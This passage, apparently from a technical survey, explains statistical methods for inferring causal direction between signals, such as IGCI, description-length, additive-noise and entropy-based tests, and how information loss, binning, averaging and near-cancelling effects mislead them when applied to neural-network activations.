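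*A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models* (2020) gives less reason to expect even independence between layers. It shows how gradient descent can work against this independence in networks that generate images, and suggests that designers may need to enforce it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) also encourage independence by design, this time between the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B. They penalise overlap between feature directions so that they can change one feature without disturbing the others. The features overlapped most without the penalty, and adding it did not noticeably reduce accuracy on school maths problems.

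### Why the kind of fit matters

Most of these findings concern directions in a whole vector of activations, while the slope score applies to a pair of single numbers. Daniušis and colleagues show that an earlier method for vectors is a special case of IGCI. Suppose Y = AX, where A is an invertible matrix of weights. If A has nothing to do with the distribution of X, then the average variance of Y's components should be close to

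(average squared stretch of A) × (average variance of X's components).

The method computes the ratio of the actual variance to this expected value in both directions and chooses the direction whose ratio is closer to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

In an invented example, X has two components, with variances 4 and 1. Three different sets of weights give these ratios:

| What the weights do | Ratio, X to Y | Ratio, Y to X | Inferred cause |
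|---|---|---|---|
| Double a direction midway between the two components | 1.00 | 0.64 | X, correct |
| Double the high-variance component | 1.36 | 0.47 | X, correct |
| Halve the high-variance component | 0.64 | 1.00 | Y, wrong |

The weights in the second and third rows are both matched to the input, but only the third row's weights reverse the answer. They even out the variances, just as the squaring function evened out the density 2x. The second row's weights exaggerate the existing differences, which makes Y look even more like an effect.

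So alignment between weights and data doesn't by itself mean that IGCI will fail. The findings on weight changes and gradients suggest that training often strengthens the directions that already vary most, which would favour the correct answer. A layer that learns to equalise its inputs would have the opposite effect. For a pair of single features, the result depends on whether the function is steep where the data are dense, which alignment between directions doesn't determine.

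An investigator could check this for a particular pair by comparing the function with the distribution of its input, but only by already knowing which signal is the input, which is what the method is meant to infer.

IGCI is also hard to apply to transformers because a later feature usually depends on many earlier ones, so its relation to any one of them is rarely one-to-one. In addition, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Where that addition is small, the relation between neighbouring states is close to a straight line, so the slope score is close to zero and gives little evidence about direction.

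### The shorter description as the causal one

IGCI is one version of a more general principle, that the causal description of the data is the shorter one. To describe X and Y together, we can describe the distribution of X and then how Y depends on X, or start with Y instead. If X is the cause, and its distribution shares no information with the mechanism, then

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)),

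up to a constant. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object in question. No algorithm can compute K in general, so practical methods replace it with the length of some specific code. SLOPE and the file compressor from the previous section are two such methods.

Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, use small neural networks to measure description length. Their method, COMIC, works as follows:

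1. Rescale both variables to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Encode X with a code designed for a standard bell curve.
3. Train a network with 20 hidden units to predict, for each X, the mean and spread of Y.
4. Add up the code lengths, repeat with X and Y swapped, and choose the direction with the shorter total.

The network in step 3 is Bayesian, which means that it has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Its code length has two parts:

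cost of the prediction errors + cost of the weights.

The second part measures how far training has moved the weights from a simple starting distribution. A network that needs precisely tuned weights therefore needs a longer code, even if it predicts well. After the rescaling in step 1, the code in step 2 has the same length for both variables, so the comparison depends only on the two networks.

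COMIC got 87 percent of directions right on 99 of the Tübingen pairs, more than any method in the earlier table. In the same comparison, IGCI got 68 percent with variables rescaled to [0, 1] and 63 percent with variables rescaled to equal variance. COMIC's mistakes were mostly among its low-confidence answers, with an AUC of 0.97.

Accuracy depends on some design choices. It falls to 78 percent with 100 hidden units instead of 20, and to 64 percent with 500. It ranges from 80 to 91 percent across different codes for the cause. Tran and colleagues warn that the bell-curve code can bias the method towards choosing the variable with the more bell-shaped distribution as the cause. They also find that accuracy drops substantially if they ignore the length of the code for the weights, which supports the idea that simplicity, as well as accurate prediction, carries information about direction.

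On simulated data with very little noise, COMIC inferred the right direction for all 100 pairs, while the two versions of IGCI got 51 and 59 percent right. In another set of 300 pairs, a neural network produces the effect from the cause. COMIC got 97 percent of these right, and IGCI got 56 or 57 percent, depending on the version. This result may not carry over to language models, because the networks had random weights. They were never fitted to their inputs, so they satisfy the assumption that training puts in doubt.

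The same objection applies to description length, as the squared variable shows. When X has density 2x and Y = X², the forward description uses a sloping density and a squaring function, while the backward description uses only a flat density and a square root. The backward description is therefore probably shorter, even though X is the cause.

The guarantee requires the cause's distribution and the mechanism to share no information. But a training procedure is a fairly short program that computes all of a network's weights from the training data and the random starting weights. If the logged prompts resemble the training data, the distribution of activations may therefore share a great deal of information with the weights that act on them. The inequality could still hold, but the theory would no longer guarantee it.

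## A squared variable, where the effect carries less information than the cause

Squaring a number discards its sign, so 2 and −2 both become 4. Many steps in neural networks merge inputs in this way. A ReLU, for example, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns every negative input into zero. The slope score doesn't apply to such steps because it needs a one-to-one function. But the cause still determines the effect, while one value of the effect can come from several values of the cause, and some methods can use this difference to identify the cause.

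In a small invented example, X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y = X². Y is then 1 or 4, each half of the time. Specifying X takes 2 bits, but specifying Y takes only 1.

### Comparing prediction errors

*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) proposes rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1, predicting each from the other, and choosing the direction with the smaller mean squared error. In the example, X predicts Y with no error. In the other direction, X averages 0 whether Y is 1 or 4, so the best prediction of X is always 0. The error is then the variance of X, which is 2.5, or 0.16 after rescaling, so this method correctly picks X as the cause.

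This only works if the regression can fit a curve. X and Y are uncorrelated, so a straight line explains nothing in either direction and the errors equal the variables' full variances. After rescaling, these are 0.25 for Y and 0.16 for X, so the rule wrongly picks Y as the cause.

The theorem behind the rule doesn't cover this example, because it assumes a one-to-one function with very little noise. The scatter plot of such a relation looks like a thick line. The line's vertical width gives the error in predicting the effect, and its horizontal width gives the error in predicting the cause. The horizontal width equals the vertical width divided by the slope. If the noise is equally large everywhere, it follows that

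backward error / forward error ≈ average of 1/slope² over the data.

Suppose a curve has slope 1/2 over the first half of its range and 3/2 over the second. The ratio is 2.2 if the data are spread evenly over the range, so the rule is right, but it drops to 0.8 if 90 percent of the data fall in the steep half, and the rule is then wrong. Blöbaum and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming, in effect, that the slope is unrelated to where the data and the noise concentrate. They acknowledge that intelligent design or a long process of adaptation could violate this assumption. Training might violate it too, just as it might violate the assumption behind the slope score.

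This assumption matters much less when the function is many-to-one. As the noise shrinks, the forward error goes to zero but the backward error doesn't, because even the exact value of Y doesn't determine the sign of X. This holds for any distribution of X in which some positive and negative values have the same square.

Blöbaum and colleagues expected information loss to widen the gap between the errors, and their simulations support this. They generated 100 pairs at each noise level and made the cause and the noise strongly dependent by mixing both from the same two hidden sources. The error comparison did far better than the additive noise test, which was right less often than guessing. In a network, a shared prompt likewise makes a signal depend on the "noise" in whatever that signal influences.

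### Testing for a function that has no inverse

The idea that non-invertible relations can reveal causal direction is older than these methods. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, credit it to Friedman and Nachman. Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Causal Network Learning with Non-Invertible Functional Relationships*, turn it into a statistical test. They assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, and proceed as follows:

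1. Fit two straight lines to Y as a function of X, one on each side of the best cut point.
2. Average the squared correlations of the two pieces, weighted by the number of points in each.
3. Repeat with X and Y swapped, and divide the larger average by the smaller.
4. Slide one piece up or down until the curve has an inverse, then resample the altered data many times to see how large the ratio gets by chance.
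5. If the observed ratio is significantly larger, choose the direction that fits better. Otherwise, leave the pair without a direction.

In the squared example, one line passes through both points with negative X and another through both points with positive X, so the forward fit is perfect. When X is predicted from its square, no line explains any of the variation in X. In Wang and Zhou's illustration, the observed ratio is 3.02, while the resampled ratios range from 1 to 1.2.

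The last step makes this test more cautious than methods that always choose a direction. When Wang and Zhou simulated 100 pairs with invertible functions, the resampling version wrongly found a direction about 5 percent of the time, as intended. They also combined the test with an algorithm that finds links and colliders, since one reliable arrow can determine the direction of others. Across six simulated networks with quadratic functions on some or all links, the combination raised the number of correct links by 15 percent on average.

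### Counting the missing bits

Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues (2016), in *Entropic Causal Inference*, measure the missing information in bits. They write the effect as Y = f(X, E), where E is independent of X and stands for everything else that affects Y. They assume that E has low entropy in the true direction, meaning that it takes few bits on average to specify E.

In the example, X determines Y, so E needs 0 bits. To produce X from Y, we need a coin flip for the sign, so the extra variable Ẽ needs 1 bit. Comparing only these extra variables correctly picks X. But Kocaoglu and colleagues argue that the comparison must also include the entropy of the supposed cause, because X and Y can have very different entropies. Their algorithm therefore compares totals:

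- X causes Y: H(X) + H(E) = 2 + 0 = 2 bits
- Y causes X: H(Y) + H(Ẽ) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

The result is a tie. Y has 1 bit less than X, and this saving exactly pays for the coin flip.

The tie depends on the symmetry of the example. If Y is an exact function of X, the forward total is H(X). The backward total can't be lower, because Ẽ must cover the uncertainty about X at the most ambiguous value of Y, which is at least the average uncertainty, H(X) − H(Y). The totals are equal only if every value of Y leaves the same amount of uncertainty about X. If we add 0 as a fifth equally likely value of X, then Y = 0 leaves no uncertainty about X, but Ẽ must still supply one bit for the other values of Y. The totals become 2.32 bits forwards and 2.52 backwards, and the method correctly picks X as the cause.

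Kocaoglu and colleagues also give a version that counts possible values instead of bits. In the four-value example, it compares 4 + 1 with 2 + 2 and wrongly picks Y as the cause. The theorem for this version doesn't cover the example, because it requires that any value of the cause can lead to any value of the effect, given a suitable E. On the real cause-effect pairs, the version that uses bits got 64 percent of the directions right, about the same as the additive noise method got in tests by Mooij and colleagues.

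### Uncorrelated but still dependent

Now add noise to the example, so that Y = X² + N, where N is 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. The best prediction of Y from X is X², which leaves N as the residual. N is independent of X, so the forward direction passes the additive noise test. In the backward direction, the best prediction of X is still always 0, so the residual is X itself:

| Y | Probability | Possible backward residuals | Average | Average square |
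|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1/2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 1/4 | −2, 2 | 0 | 4 |

As in the two-coin example, the residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y. A full test of independence therefore correctly picks X as the cause, while a test of correlation accepts both directions.

The full test also works here without noise, unlike for an exact one-to-one relation, because the size of the backward residual varies with Y. The residual is ±1 when Y is 1 and ±2 when Y is 4.

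This fits a theorem by Zhang and Hyvärinen, which Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2014) cite in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*. Under some conditions on the noise and the smoothness of the function, the theorem sorts the cases where the causal direction can't be identified into five classes. In every class, the function is either linear or strictly monotonic, meaning it always rises or always falls. Peters and colleagues conclude that the causal direction is identifiable whenever the function isn't one-to-one.

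Hoyer and colleagues had already tested such a case. They simulated four variables, one of which was the square of another plus noise, and took 500 samples. The simplest graph that passed their independence tests was the true one.

### Timing how fast a network learns each direction

The difference between correlation and independence also matters for Tamim's convergence-time method, which picks the direction a neural network learns faster. Tamim standardises both variables to variance 1 and trains each network until its error on held-out data falls below 0.05.

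On simulated data, Tamim ran the method 30 times for each function, using six combinations of network and training algorithm. For Y = X³ plus noise, the method was right in 26 runs with standardised variables but only 6 without. Unstandardised, Y has a variance of about 15, so the forward network takes longer to reach the same absolute error. For an exponential function and a sine, the method was right in all 30 runs each. Tamim's theorem covers only one-to-one functions of an X that can take any value. The sine is not one-to-one over that range, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the paper lists it as one-to-one.

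The proof has a more basic problem in its first step, which wrongly assumes that any non-constant function of Y must be correlated with Y. If Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, Y² isn't constant, but its correlation with Y is zero. The proof uses this assumption to claim that the backward residual stays correlated with Y until the backward network has learned the best possible prediction, because the network's remaining mistake is a non-constant function of Y. Wang and Zhou point out that many regression techniques make the residual uncorrelated with the predictor by design.

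The claim also compares an unfinished backward network with a finished forward one. If the argument were valid, an unfinished forward network would also have correlated residuals, and Tamim's own derivation shows that a finished backward network would not have them.

The next step in the proof assumes that, after standardising, the lowest achievable error is larger in the backward direction. Tamim doesn't prove this, and it can be false. Suppose half of the values of X lie in a narrow cluster around 0 and half in a narrow cluster around 10. Let Y rise one for one with X inside each cluster, but by only 1 in total across the gap, and add noise much narrower than the clusters. The function is one-to-one, and before standardising, the prediction errors are about the same in both directions. But X has a standard deviation of about 5 and Y of about 0.5, so after standardising, the forward error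 is about 100 times the backward error. The backward network could then reach a threshold that the forward network never reaches.

Tamim treats Y = X² as a case where the method must fail. The paper claims that the direction of an additive noise model is never identifiable if the function isn't one-to-one, and cites the proposition in Peters and colleagues that lists the five classes. But Peters and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from that proposition in the text that follows it. They also show separately that when X and the noise are both Gaussian, the direction is identifiable for any smooth nonlinear function, including a square, so if Tamim's method fails on X², the data aren't the reason.

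It isn't clear that the method fails here. After standardising, always predicting 0 leaves an error of 1, which is twenty times the threshold of 0.05. Under the stated stopping rule, a backward network that learns to predict 0 should therefore run until it hits the limit on training steps, rather than finish first as Tamim claims. The forward network should finish first if the noise is small enough for its error to reach 0.05, which for a standard Gaussian X requires a noise variance below about 0.105.

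Tamim's reported results for X² contradict one another:

- The text describes a failure in all 30 runs.
- A table counts all 30 runs as correct, but for the wrong reasons.
- A plot shows negative scores in 29 of 30 runs, which by Tamim's definition means that the method picked X, the right answer.
- A separate experiment reports 10 wrong answers out of 10, with the backward network finishing after 8 to 25 steps.

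Some scores in the plot go down to about −3,000, which fits the stated stopping rule and its limit of 3,000 steps. The 8 to 25 steps don't fit that rule, and would make more sense if training stopped once the error levelled off. So the method's result for a many-to-one function may depend on the stopping rule, with a fixed error threshold favouring X and a rule based on levelling off favouring Y.

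### ReLU, thresholds and top-k selection

Squaring gives a number and its negative the same output, but the steps that lose information in a network usually lack this symmetry. The table below shows the results of three methods on other mechanisms. X takes the same four values as before, except in the last row, where X is 1 or −1 and a second, independent input Q is 2 or −2. The threshold outputs 1 for positive X and 0 for negative X. None of the mechanisms has added noise.

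| Mechanism | Smaller prediction error | Additive noise test | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X² | X, correct | X, correct | Tie |
| ReLU of X | X, correct | X, correct | X, correct |
| Threshold on X | X, correct | Tie | Tie |
| Y = X + Q | Y, wrong | Tie | Tie |

The ReLU is the easiest case. It maps both −2 and −1 to 0 but leaves 1 and 2 distinct, so the uncertainty about X depends on Y. This lets the additive noise test reject the backward direction and breaks the tie in total entropy. GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, also loses information, because it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and then comes back up.

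Wang and Zhou's test is less suited to a ReLU, even though a ReLU has no inverse. The test measures fit by correlation, which can't show how well a flat line fits, and a ReLU is flat for negative inputs. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and there is very little noise, both directions score about one half, so the test can't pick a direction.

The additive noise test fails on the threshold because the threshold splits X into two groups with the same spread. Predicting X from Y leaves a residual of 0.5 or −0.5 whether Y is 0 or 1, so the residual is independent of Y. Noise can make the problem worse. Suppose X is 0, 1, 10 or 11 with equal probability. A threshold outputs 0 for the two low values and 10 for the two high ones, and independent noise then adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y now takes the same four values as X, and within each group, low or high, every combination of X and Y is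 equally likely. Swapping X and Y leaves the data unchanged, so no method can find the direction from these data alone.

Hoyer and colleagues describe a continuous version of this example, in which the function is flat wherever there are data. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) shows that a continuous function can hide the direction only if it is constant on some intervals, apart from known exceptions such as straight lines with Gaussian variables. A function with flat stretches may therefore hide the direction, but not always. The ReLU, for example, has a flat stretch and doesn't hide it.

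Some sparse autoencoders use top-k selection, which keeps the k strongest features at each position and sets the others to zero. This loses information about the original strengths of the features set to zero. But a feature with strength 3 may stay at 3 on one prompt and become 0 on another, depending on the strengths of the other features, so its original strength alone doesn't determine its output.

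Suppose a feature has strength 1 or 3, its only rival has strength 2 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. If only the stronger one survives, the feature's output is 3 in one case out of four and 0 otherwise. The rescaled error is 0.125 for predicting the output from the input and 0.167 for the reverse, so choosing the direction with the smaller error correctly identifies the input as the cause.

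But this success has little to do with cause and effect. When both signals have only two values, each prediction error equals the variance of the predicted signal times (1 − r²), where r is their correlation. The correlation is the same in both directions, so the rule picks the signal with the larger variance as the cause, which is the one that is on closer to half the time. In the earlier record of 100 runs, X was on in 40 and Y in 50, so the rule would pick Y, even though both causal orders fit those data equally well. For features that are rarely on, it would always pick the more common one.

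### When the effect has other inputs

The last row of the table shows a more general problem. X is upstream of Y = X + Q, but here the effect carries more information than the cause. Y can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and each of these values determines X, but X doesn't determine Y because Q is unknown. The error comparison therefore wrongly picks Y as the upstream variable. A comparison of only the extra bits would also pick Y, because computing Y from X takes 1 extra bit for Q and computing X from Y takes none.

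This situation is common in a transformer, where a later feature usually combines many earlier ones. The later feature may reveal a lot about one of its inputs while that input reveals little about it. Loss is a more reliable guide when Y depends almost entirely on X, as when X is the input to a ReLU and Y is its output, but then the network's wiring already shows which comes first.

When Y depends only on X, losing information helps the error comparison because a function can predict the effect perfectly from the cause but not the cause from the effect. It also helps the additive noise test if the remaining uncertainty about X varies with Y, and Wang and Zhou's test if the curve turns back on itself. The slope score needs an inverse, which no longer exists when information is lost. Correlation checks can miss the dependence because positive and negative values cancel out. In the entropy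 comparison, the effect's lower entropy can exactly offset the bits needed to recover the cause.

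## Unrecorded steps and coarse measurements

When squaring or a ReLU discards information, the effect contains less information than the cause, which can help identify the cause. An investigator can lose more information by leaving steps unrecorded or measuring signals coarsely. This loss can affect either variable, so it often hides the causal direction or makes it appear reversed.

### Skipping the steps in between

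An additive noise model can hold for every step of a chain but not for the chain as a whole. In an invented example, X is 1 or 3, a hidden mediator Z is X plus noise of 1 or −1, and Y = Z²:

| X | Possible Z | Possible Y | Average Y | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 2 | ±2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 16 | 10 | ±6 |

Each step fits the model, the second with zero noise. But the residual from predicting Y from X is three times as large when X is 3, because squaring Z amplifies the noise more when X is larger. If the second step were Y = 2Z, the residual would be ±2 for both values of X, and the whole chain would still fit the model.

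*When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators* (Meier, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chain of additive-noise steps can't be written as a single additive-noise step exactly when Y depends nonlinearly on at least one hidden mediator. In that case, a strict test of residuals can't identify the cause, even with unlimited data.

The test can also strongly favor the wrong direction. Suppose X and the noise are Gaussian with equal variance, Z is their sum, and Y = Z³. As in the earlier Gaussian example, X equals Z/2 plus noise that is independent of Z. Since Y determines Z exactly, X is also a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. The backward model therefore fits, while the forward model fails because cubing makes the spread of the noise depend on X. As a result, the test picks Y as the cause. Meier and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no model of the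 same kind fits in the backward direction.

This matters for comparisons between distant layers. Comparing a feature after layer 5 with one after layer 20 skips the fourteen states in between, and the layers that produce those states contain nonlinear steps.

### A method for hidden mediators

Meier and colleagues propose a method called bivariate denoising diffusion (BiDD). It borrows from diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to remove noise that someone has added to the data. It works as follows:

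1. Add Gaussian noise to Y, at many different strengths.
2. Train a network to predict the added noise from the noisy Y and the intact X.
3. Measure how far the predicted noise depends on X.
4. Repeat with X and Y swapped. Choose as the cause the intact variable that has the weaker dependence at more of the noise strengths.

For example, when Y = X + N, the network can subtract X from the noisy Y, which leaves N plus the added noise. Neither depends on X, so the best prediction doesn't either. In the other direction, the best prediction does depend on Y if N isn't Gaussian.

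The table gives the percentage of correct directions on simulated pairs with one hidden mediator and 1,000 samples. RESIT is the ordinary additive noise test, and CANM is an earlier method for hidden mediators.

| Mechanism | Noise | BiDD | RESIT | CANM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uniform | 83 | 93 | 10 |
| Random neural network | Gaussian | 87 | 70 | 93 |
| Random neural network | Uniform | 97 | 67 | 87 |
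| Quadratic | Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quadratic | Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tanh | Gaussian | 80 | 87 | 50 |
| Tanh | Uniform | 83 | 100 | 10 |

With one mediator, BiDD averages 90 percent and RESIT, the ordinary test, does surprisingly well at 88. When the test must return a direction, it returns the one with the less dependent residual, which is often still the right one. The experiments are small. The paper reports 20 data sets per setting, although percentages such as 97 would fit 30 better, and even with 30, a ten-point gap is only three data sets.

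BiDD has a clearer advantage in longer chains. With tanh functions and uniform noise, RESIT's accuracy fell to about 60 percent as Meier and colleagues added mediators, while BiDD's stayed at around 95. Without a mediator, BiDD got between 77 and 100 percent right, but the main results include no other methods for that setting. On the Tübingen pairs, BiDD got 64 percent right, compared with 62 for RESIT and 69 for the best method in the comparison.

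The proof that BiDD finds the right direction covers only chains without a nonlinear mediator, where the ordinary test works too. For chains with a nonlinear mediator, which BiDD was designed for, Meier and colleagues offer a conjecture and simulations. They also assume no confounders and independent noise at each step, and a shared prompt violates both assumptions. In a network, though, an investigator can avoid hidden mediators by logging the layers in between.

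### On/off signals with equal rates

Recording a feature only as on or off can remove all evidence of direction. Here is an invented log of 1,000 runs:

| | Y on | Y off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| X off | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

X and Y are each on in 10 percent of runs, so swapping their names leaves the table unchanged. The same is true of any two on/off signals with equal rates. If each signal is on in a share p of runs, and both are on in a share a, then each is on alone in p − a. Swapping the names exchanges only the two cells where one signal is on alone, and those cells are equal.

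The log of 100 runs in the first section also fitted both directions, but with different probabilities, so an extra assumption could have favoured one of them. Here the probabilities are the same in both directions. Whichever signal is the cause, it is on in 10 percent of runs, and the effect follows with probability 0.6 when the cause is on and 0.044 when it is off. An assumption about noise or simplicity can't favour either direction unless it treats X and Y differently from the start, but an experiment that forces X on can still distinguish them.

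In a real log the two middle counts might be 43 and 37 by chance, and a method that always outputs an order would then be basing it on sampling error. An investigator can also unintentionally give every feature the same rate by marking each one as "on" in the 5 percent of runs where it is strongest. No pair of features can then be ordered from its table.

If the rates differ, that difference is the only asymmetry in the table, and it is weak evidence about cause because it depends on which prompts the investigator chose and where they set each threshold. *Information-Theoretic Approximation to Causal Models* (2020) lists equal rates as one of two conditions under which an additive noise model for on/off variables fits in both directions. The other condition is that the signals are both on as often as they are both off. In that case, swapping both X with Y and "on" with "off" leaves the table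 unchanged.

Measuring more on/off signals doesn't remove the problem. Deng and Aragam (2025), in *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data*, prove that if every combination of values can occur, some causal model reproduces the data exactly for any order of the variables. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders. To narrow these down, they look for the graph with the fewest links, which under mild assumptions identifies the correct class of equivalent graphs. Colliders can then reveal the direction of some links.

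Recording more levels can help identify the causal direction. *Ordinal Causal Discovery* (2022) shows that its model for ordered categories can generally do so if at least one of the two variables has three or more levels. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, prove a similar result for whole numbers, with rare exceptions. For example, let X be 1, 2 or 3, and let Y be X plus 0 or 1. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 2, X can be 1 or 2. The backward residual therefore depends on Y, and the test correctly identifies X as the cause. Recording features as off, weak or strong may capture evidence of direction that an on/off record lacks.

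### Rounding and binning

Coarse measurements can also make two signals look directly linked when they aren't. Suppose A is 1, 2, 3 or 4, B copies A, and C copies B. Once we know B, A adds no information about C. But if the log records B only as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), A and C still match exactly among the runs where B is low, so they appear directly linked. When all three signals appear directly linked to one another, every causal order fits the data.

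*A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for continuous variables in chains and forks. Its method for correcting the problem assumes that each binned variable comes from a hidden Gaussian one. The method estimates the edges of the bins from the share of data in each, then finds the correlation that best explains how often each combination of bins occurs. This helps establish which links exist, but it can't give the direction for a single pair, because the reconstructed variables are jointly Gaussian and fit both directions equally well.

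Errors about which variables are linked can then cause errors about the direction of the links. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that search algorithms use the same test results to remove links and to orient the rest. Binning can make these tests more stable in very small samples, but it often weakens faint nonlinear dependencies.

Coarse measurements cause a different problem for methods that assume independence of cause and mechanism. Suppose Y is on when X is 2 and off when X is 1, but the log records both values as "low". How often Y is on when X is low then depends on what fraction of the low values are 2s, so the recorded mechanism changes with the distribution of the cause even though the real one doesn't. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) concludes that the bins must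 be fine enough that the exact value within a bin doesn't matter. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) adds that no known binning method provably preserves the causal relationship.

Even ordinary number formats round values. bfloat16, a common format for activations, has only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2, so a long log will contain many repeats. Mooij and colleagues point out that the slope score is undefined when a value occurs twice, because it divides by the gap between neighbouring values. Early implementations avoided this by deleting the repeats.

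### Averaging over tokens or time

The Causal Concept Graphs method averages each feature in GPT-2 over all the tokens of a text, which discards the order of the tokens. Suppose feature B at each token copies the value feature A had one token earlier. Over 100 tokens, the two averages differ only because of the tokens at either end, and they would be just as close if A copied B.

Averaging also breaks the additive noise model when the function is curved. Suppose Y = X², and X is 2 at both tokens of one text, and 1 and 3 at the two tokens of another. X averages 2 in both texts, but Y averages 4 in the first and 5 in the second. The average of X no longer determines the average of Y, which also depends on how X varies within the text.

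Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, prove that the additive noise form survives averaging only if the function is a straight line. They study gene measurements that pool many cells. In 1,000 simulations per setting, they measured how precisely an additive noise method recovered the causal direction:

| Function | Summary | Precision before | Precision after |
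|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| Linear | Median | 1.000 | 0.613 |
| Nonlinear | Mean | 0.958 | 0.450 |
| Nonlinear | Median | 0.967 | 0.591 |

The theorem doesn't explain the drop in the first row, since a linear relation stays linear when its variables are averaged. A likely reason is that averages of many values are closer to Gaussian, which hides the direction of a linear relation. Tests for links in forks, where one variable causes two others, held up better in the linear case. Using means lowered their precision only from 0.943 to 0.932 with linear functions, but from 0.846 to 0.402 with nonlinear functions.

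Luo and colleagues assume that the averaged samples are independent, as separate cells might be, but tokens in a text influence later ones. Results for time series are therefore closer to the case of text. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that averaging over time can make a one-way influence look like feedback in both directions. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) describes an exception for linear processes. If each average covers enough time steps, the averages behave like independent samples, and methods that ignore time can recover the causal links. But long averages also tend to be more Gaussian, which weakens the non-Gaussian signal that methods such as LiNGAM rely on.

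### Keeping one direction of a large vector

A probe typically reduces thousands of activations to one number by measuring them along a single direction. Climate scientists similarly summarise sea temperatures across the Pacific by an average or by the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) shows how such summaries can miss a strong causal link. For example, an analysis of the first components won't find a link between the second components. A network's most variable direction may likewise have little to do with its decision.

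Measuring a mediator along only one direction can cause the opposite error. Suppose X affects Y only through one layer, partly along a direction for tone and partly along a direction for topic. If the probe records only tone, X and Y remain dependent after we account for the probe's reading, so X seems to affect Y without going through the layer.

Ninad and colleagues recommend testing whole vectors where possible, but these tests become unreliable when the vectors are large. As a compromise, they propose a procedure called Adag, which adjusts the summaries until the independences among them agree well enough with what is known about the full vectors.

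### Weak links in finite samples

Even exact records of every step come from a limited number of runs. Many methods also assume faithfulness, described earlier, which means that influences never cancel out exactly. But influences that nearly cancel out can still make a test give the wrong result.

In an invented linear example, X, M and Y all have variance 1. X raises M with weight 0.8, M raises Y with weight 0.6, and X lowers Y directly with weight 0.45. The indirect effect of X on Y is 0.48, so the total effect is 0.03. With 1,000 samples, the typical sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a test would probably find X and Y independent. A method that looks for colliders would then wrongly infer that Y causes M. Exact cancellation caused a similar error in the LiNGAM example.

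A stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, requires every dependence implied by the graph to be stronger than some threshold λ. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) estimates how often random nonlinear systems meet this condition. Among systems with sparse six-variable graphs, only about half met it at λ = 0.03, and about 20 percent at λ = 0.1. For linear systems, Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that the share meeting it falls exponentially as graphs become larger or denser.

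Olko and colleagues then tested how well neural networks can recover small graphs under favourable conditions. They generated 90 data sets from graphs with five variables and about five links, using small random networks as the mechanisms. For each variable and each possible set of causes, they trained separate networks of the same type as those that generated the data. They then scored every possible graph, so errors couldn't result from a poor search. They counted a graph as correct if it was equivalent to the true one.

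| Samples | Correct graphs out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

With 8,000 samples, almost a quarter of the links were still wrong on average. In a closer look at ten data sets of that size, an average of 1.3 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the true one, compared with 45.5 for 800 samples.

Four published neural methods also did poorly. On graphs with ten variables, their F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. F1 accounts for both missed and false links, and a perfect score is 1. Increasing the data from 20 to 8,000 samples did not consistently improve the results. The methods tended to make fewer errors on data sets with a higher estimated λ, but the rank correlation was only −0.46, so near-violations of faithfulness probably explain only part of the difficulty.

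These results come from random mechanisms, and inferring the order of computations could be easier or harder in a trained network. An investigator can log millions of runs, which would reveal much weaker links than 8,000 samples can, but near-cancellation might be more common in trained weights.

Olko and colleagues cite work suggesting that data from interventions can remove the need to assume faithfulness. In the example with X, M and Y, an experimenter could overwrite M and leave X alone. Y would then change by 0.6 for each unit of change in M, which would show that M is upstream of Y.

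## Tests on a microprocessor and simulated neurons whose wiring is known

Invented examples and random graphs show how a direction method can fail, but not how often it fails on a system that does useful work. Most published tests don't show this either. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on inferring causal graphs and found that fewer than one in ten checked predictions about interventions. It also cites work showing that sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order in some synthetic benchmarks. Neuroscientists want to infer a brain's wiring from its activity, and they have tested their methods on a microprocessor and on simulated neurons, whose wiring is known.

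### Using the past of one signal to predict another

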